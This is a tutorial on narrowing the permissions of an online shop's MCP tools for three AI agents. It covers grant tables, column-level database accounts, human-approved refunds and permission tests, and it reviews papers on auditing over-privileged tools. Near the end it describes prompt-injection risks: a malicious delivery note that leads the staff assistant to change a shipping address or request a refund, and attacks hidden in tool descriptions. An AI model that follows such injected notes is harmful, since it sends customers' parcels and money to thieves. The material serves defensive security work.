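For each action, the developers write down its effect, whether anyone can undo it, which credential it uses, which agents can call it and who has to approve it. In the original tool, every action uses an account that can write to every table, can be called by all three agents and needs nobody's approval. The actions differ in their effects and in whether anyone can undo them, so the developers also note which agents need each one.

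| Action | Effect | Can be undone? | Agents that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get` | Returns one order | Nothing to undo | All three |
| `search` | Returns all matching orders | Nothing to undo | All three |
| `update` | Overwrites fields of an order | Only if somebody knows the old values | Staff assistant |
| `refund` | Sends money to a customer | No | Staff assistant |
| `delete` | Removes an order's record | Only from a backup | None |

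Reading the function's code is not enough to fill in the effect column, because other programs may react to a change. Suppose the developers run each action on a test order and compare the database and outgoing mail before and after. They find that setting an order's status to `shipped` makes the warehouse software email the customer. The email can't be unsent, so they decide to let agents set the status only to `open` or `stale`.

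With three agents and five actions, there are 15 agent-action pairs. Nine of them are writes, and none of the nine needs approval.

### Four tools instead of one

The developers replace `orders` with `get_order`, `search_orders`, `update_order` and `refund_order`. The two reading actions could safely share a tool, but they take different arguments, so each gets its own schema.

No agent gets a tool for deletion. Employees can still delete an order on the shop's administration page, under their own login. The nightly job now only reads orders, and its final output is a list of those it classifies as stale. Ordinary code saves the list for the morning, and an employee who agrees with it can ask the staff assistant to mark those orders.

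The new `update_order` changes one order at a time and keeps the old values:

```python
def update_order(order_id, address=None, status=None):
    with editor.transaction():
        old = editor.lock_order(order_id)
        if old.status == "shipped":
            raise ValueError("This order has already left")
        editor.save_history(old)
        editor.change(order_id, address, status)
```

The history makes mistaken updates reversible, which they weren't in the original tool. The check on `shipped` is needed because correcting an address in the database doesn't bring back a parcel that has already been sent.

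### From a comment to a check

The comment "support agent: get and search only" becomes an entry in a table that the server consults on every call:

```python
GRANTS = {
    "chat": {"get_order", "search_orders"},
}

def call_tool(agent, name, args):
    if name not in GRANTS.get(agent, set()):
        raise PermissionError(f"{agent} may not call {name}")
    return TOOLS[agent][name](**args)
```

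The server works out `agent` from the calling program's credential, so the model can't change it. An agent missing from the table gets an empty set, which the server treats as no access. The server uses the same table to decide which tools to list for each agent.

The developers then replace the all-powerful database account with narrower ones. In PostgreSQL, they can grant access to individual columns:

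```sql
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, status, total)
    ON orders TO chat_reader;
GRANT SELECT (id, status, created_at)
    ON orders TO job_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO staff_reader;
GRANT SELECT (id, address, status), UPDATE (address, status)
    ON orders TO order_editor;
GRANT INSERT ON order_history TO order_editor;
```

A fifth account, `refund_writer`, can record refunds. None of the five can delete anything, and the nightly job's account can't read delivery notes.

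These grants restrict columns but not rows. `chat_reader` can read every customer's orders, and only the handler's check on the logged-in customer limits the chat agent to that customer's orders. PostgreSQL can also restrict rows, which the developers could add as a second safeguard.

### Refunds that wait for an employee

Earlier, a refund waited for approval on a staff-only page. The shop writes the staff assistant's host itself, so it can use elicitation instead and put the question in the employee's conversation. In simplified code:

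```python
def refund_order(order_id, amount, request):
    if not request.host_can_ask:
        return "Refused: nobody can approve this refund"
    terms = (request.user, order_id, amount)
    if request.answer is None:
        return ask(f"Refund {amount} euros on order {order_id}?",
                   state=sign(terms, valid_minutes=10))
    if request.answer != "accept" or not use_once(request.state, terms):
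        return "Nothing was refunded"
    pay_refund(order_id, amount)
```

The server fills in `request`, which doesn't appear in the schema the model receives. On the first call, the function returns a question, written by the server's code rather than the model, and a signed record of the terms. The host then sends the record back with the employee's answer.

The record passes through the host, where somebody could alter it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore requires servers to treat it as attacker-controlled input, and to protect it against tampering if it affects authorization. Servers should also include the user's identity, a short expiry and a digest of the call's main arguments in the record. These measures don't stop somebody from using the same record twice within the ten minutes, so the server has to enforce single use itself, which `use_once`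 does along with all the other measures.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires a host to declare with each request whether it can put questions to a user, and lets the user accept, decline or close the dialog without choosing. `pay_refund` pays only after the user explicitly accepts. It also checks that an order's total refunds don't exceed its price, in case a colleague has already paid the customer by hand.

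EU payment law has a similar rule for online purchases. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the rules under the 2015 payments directive, requires that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be specific to both. The rule applies to payers rather than shops issuing refunds, but it is a well-established precedent for approving exact terms instead of a general kind of action.

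Refusing when nobody can answer is a small problem for the shop, because it can add the dialog to its own host. Yao and colleagues found that most hosts don't relay such questions by default, so a server built for other people's hosts is better off with a separate approval page.

### Grants for each agent

Finally, the developers complete the table of grants:

```python
reads = {"get_order", "search_orders"}

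GRANTS = {
    "chat": reads,
    "nightly": reads,
    "staff": reads | {"update_order", "refund_order"},
}
```

Two agents now have the same tool names but not the same powers, because the server builds each agent's tools with a different account and filter:

| Agent | Tools | What they cover | Account | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat agent | Both reads | The logged-in customer's orders | `chat_reader` | Nobody |
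| Nightly job | Both reads | Numbers, dates and statuses of all orders | `job_reader` | Nobody |
| Staff assistant | Both reads | All orders | `staff_reader` | Nobody |
| Staff assistant | `update_order` | Address or status of an order that hasn't shipped | `order_editor` | Nobody |
| Staff assistant | `refund_order` | Refunds up to the order's price | `refund_writer` | The employee, each time |

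The count of agent-action pairs falls by nearly half, and almost all of the unapproved writes disappear:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-action pairs | 15 | 8 |
| Pairs that only read | 6 | 6 |
| Pairs that write | 9 | 2 |
| Writes without approval | 9 | 1 |

The remaining unapproved write is the staff assistant's reversible update. The count is a useful summary, but it weights an address change and a deletion equally. It also doesn't reflect the improvement in reading. There are six reading pairs both before and after, even though the chat agent could originally show a stranger any customer's address and now has no access to addresses.

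### What the repair costs

The staff assistant's requests grow by about 600 tokens, and the other two agents' by about 200. Somebody has to store and renew five database passwords instead of one. All three programs need changes because `orders` no longer exists. Keeping it available for a while would make the transition easier, but any agent that could still call it would keep all its old powers.

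Employees also have new work. If two of the staff assistant's eight writes in a morning are refunds, employees answer two prompts. They also have to review the nightly job's list. If the list is always right, the shop might reasonably let the job mark orders as stale by itself, since an employee can reverse that.

Several harms remain possible:

- A malicious delivery note could persuade the staff assistant to change the address on an order that is about to leave. The history would show the old address, but if nobody looks before the parcel ships, a thief receives it. A shop that sells expensive goods should require approval for address changes too.
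- A bug in the customer filter could let the chat agent read another customer's order. The narrow account would limit the leak to an order's number, customer number, status and total.
- An employee could approve a refund that a malicious note asked for. An order number and an amount may look perfectly ordinary, so the dialog should also include the customer's name and the reason for the refund.

### Tests that keep it repaired

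To keep the repair in place, the developers test the calls that the server must refuse. Three agents and four tools make 12 pairs, of which the shop has granted eight, so the other four must fail:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("agent, tool", [
    ("chat", "update_order"), ("chat", "refund_order"),
    ("nightly", "update_order"), ("nightly", "refund_order"),
])
def test_refused(agent, tool):
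    before = copy_of(orders_db)
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        connect(agent).call(tool, VALID_ARGUMENTS[tool])
    assert copy_of(orders_db) == before
```

The test sends the call directly instead of relying on a model to request it. The arguments must be valid, or the server might reject the call for a missing order number and the developers would mistake that for a working permission check. They can rule this out by calling `update_order` as the staff assistant, with the same arguments, and confirming that the call succeeds.

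Two more tests of refusals belong in this group. One checks that the chat agent gets an error when it asks for another customer's order. The other tries to write with each reading account and checks that the database itself returns an error. This second test skips the handlers, so it still works if somebody breaks them.

Another group of tests runs with no human available. A test host that doesn't declare support for elicitation requests a refund as the staff assistant, and the test passes only if no money moves. The developers repeat the test with an employee who declines, an employee who closes the dialog, an expired approval, an already used approval, and an amount that changes after approval. They also run the whole nightly job and check that it produces its list and leaves the database unchanged.

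The last test compares the server's tools with the inventory, which the developers now keep in a file next to the code:

```python
def test_every_tool_is_classified():
    for tool in server.all_tools():
        entry = INVENTORY[tool.name]         # fails for a new tool
        assert entry.schema == tool.schema   # fails for a new option
        assert entry.effect in {"read", "write"}
```

The check has to compare schemas as well as names, because a developer can add an action such as `refund` to an existing tool without renaming it. The schema comparison then fails, and somebody has to classify the new action. The comparison won't detect a change to what a handler does if the schema stays the same, so in that case the main protection is the database account's permissions.

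The host needs to run the same check on tools from other companies' servers. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* warns that almost all hosts enable new tools as soon as a server adds them, so an update that adds `delete_repository` reaches agents without anyone's approval. The 2025 paper recommends that the host block the unapproved tool and clearly notify someone instead of failing silently.

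### What automated review can find

A small shop can take its inventory by hand, but a company with hundreds of servers will want software to help. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents one such program, mcp-sec-audit. Its static part searches Python code and tool descriptions for patterns such as `subprocess.run`, which starts another program. Its dynamic part runs the server in a container, sends hostile arguments to its tools, and records the files, network connections and programs the server uses.

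On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the static part flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it can't yet analyse JavaScript. The dynamic part flagged all nine. However, five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The monitor may have reacted to something all five do, such as normal startup activity. The evaluation included no safe servers, so it can't show how often the program raises false alarms.

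The static rules also flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) from MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool descriptions. Huang and colleagues report a 100% detection rate, but only for samples that contain the indicators their rules look for.

They suggest running the static part on every proposed code change and blocking any it rates a critical risk. Going by their own results, that threshold is too high, because a test tool that runs commands, writes files and opens network connections was rated only medium, and nothing in their evaluation reached critical.

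*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) describes a more systematic way to derive a tool's effects from its code. An analyser follows every path the code could take, including through library functions, and lists each effect the tool could have. In the paper's example, a tool described as only writing a file also sends usage statistics over the network, and the list, called a synopsis, contains both effects.

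A synopsis can show that a tool writes files, but not whether a path chosen later will be inside the user's project. The tool's developers therefore wrap each effect in a small sandbox that receives its limits with every call, and the analyser verifies that every effect is wrapped.

Adam and colleagues tested this on one server in three scenarios, each with an acceptable version and a harmful one. In one scenario, an agent publishes a project that may contain a secret key. The synopsis alone led to the right decision in five of the six cases and blocked a legitimate task in the sixth. With the sandboxes added, all six decisions were right. A single fixed sandbox around the whole server got three right, which is no better than allowing everything.

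Six cases are enough to demonstrate the approach but too few to estimate its error rate. The researchers also supplied a suitable policy for each case, so they didn't test how well a person or a model could write one. Their prototype analyses only Rust, and they expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript, the usual languages for such tools. The analysis can't follow an effect into a shell command, a database or a web API.

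For the shop, the biggest of these gaps is that neither program's categories separate reading a database from changing it. `get_order` and `update_order` both send a query over the network and differ only in the query's text and the account used to run it, so both programs would probably report the same effect for the two tools.

Generated permission lists have a similar limit. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) used language models to read the code of 296 popular MCP servers and list the permissions each one needs. Two of the researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 of the servers, and the generated lists matched theirs on 787 of 816 permissions. The paper's more prominent figure, 80.9% accuracy according to the servers' own developers, appears to rest on only 21 clear verdicts from 96 requests. A sandbox that enforced the lists stopped servers from contacting unlisted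 addresses, but it didn't stop an SQL injection attack, because the vulnerable server needed access to its database.

Software may also fail to find the tools. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains that MCP servers register tools in many ways and often pass arguments through several helper functions before using them. The destructive tools that Yao and colleagues' search program missed were often registered indirectly, for example by code that generated them from a table.

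*Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that source code can't reveal the settings of a running system. Even a perfect reading of the shop's code wouldn't show whether the chat agent's process logs in as `chat_reader` or as the old administrator. Running the tools avoids this problem. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a program that infers which files each tool should affect, runs the tool, and checks the result against that inference. To do the same for its orders, the shop could call every tool on a test copy of the database each night and compare the changes with the inventory.
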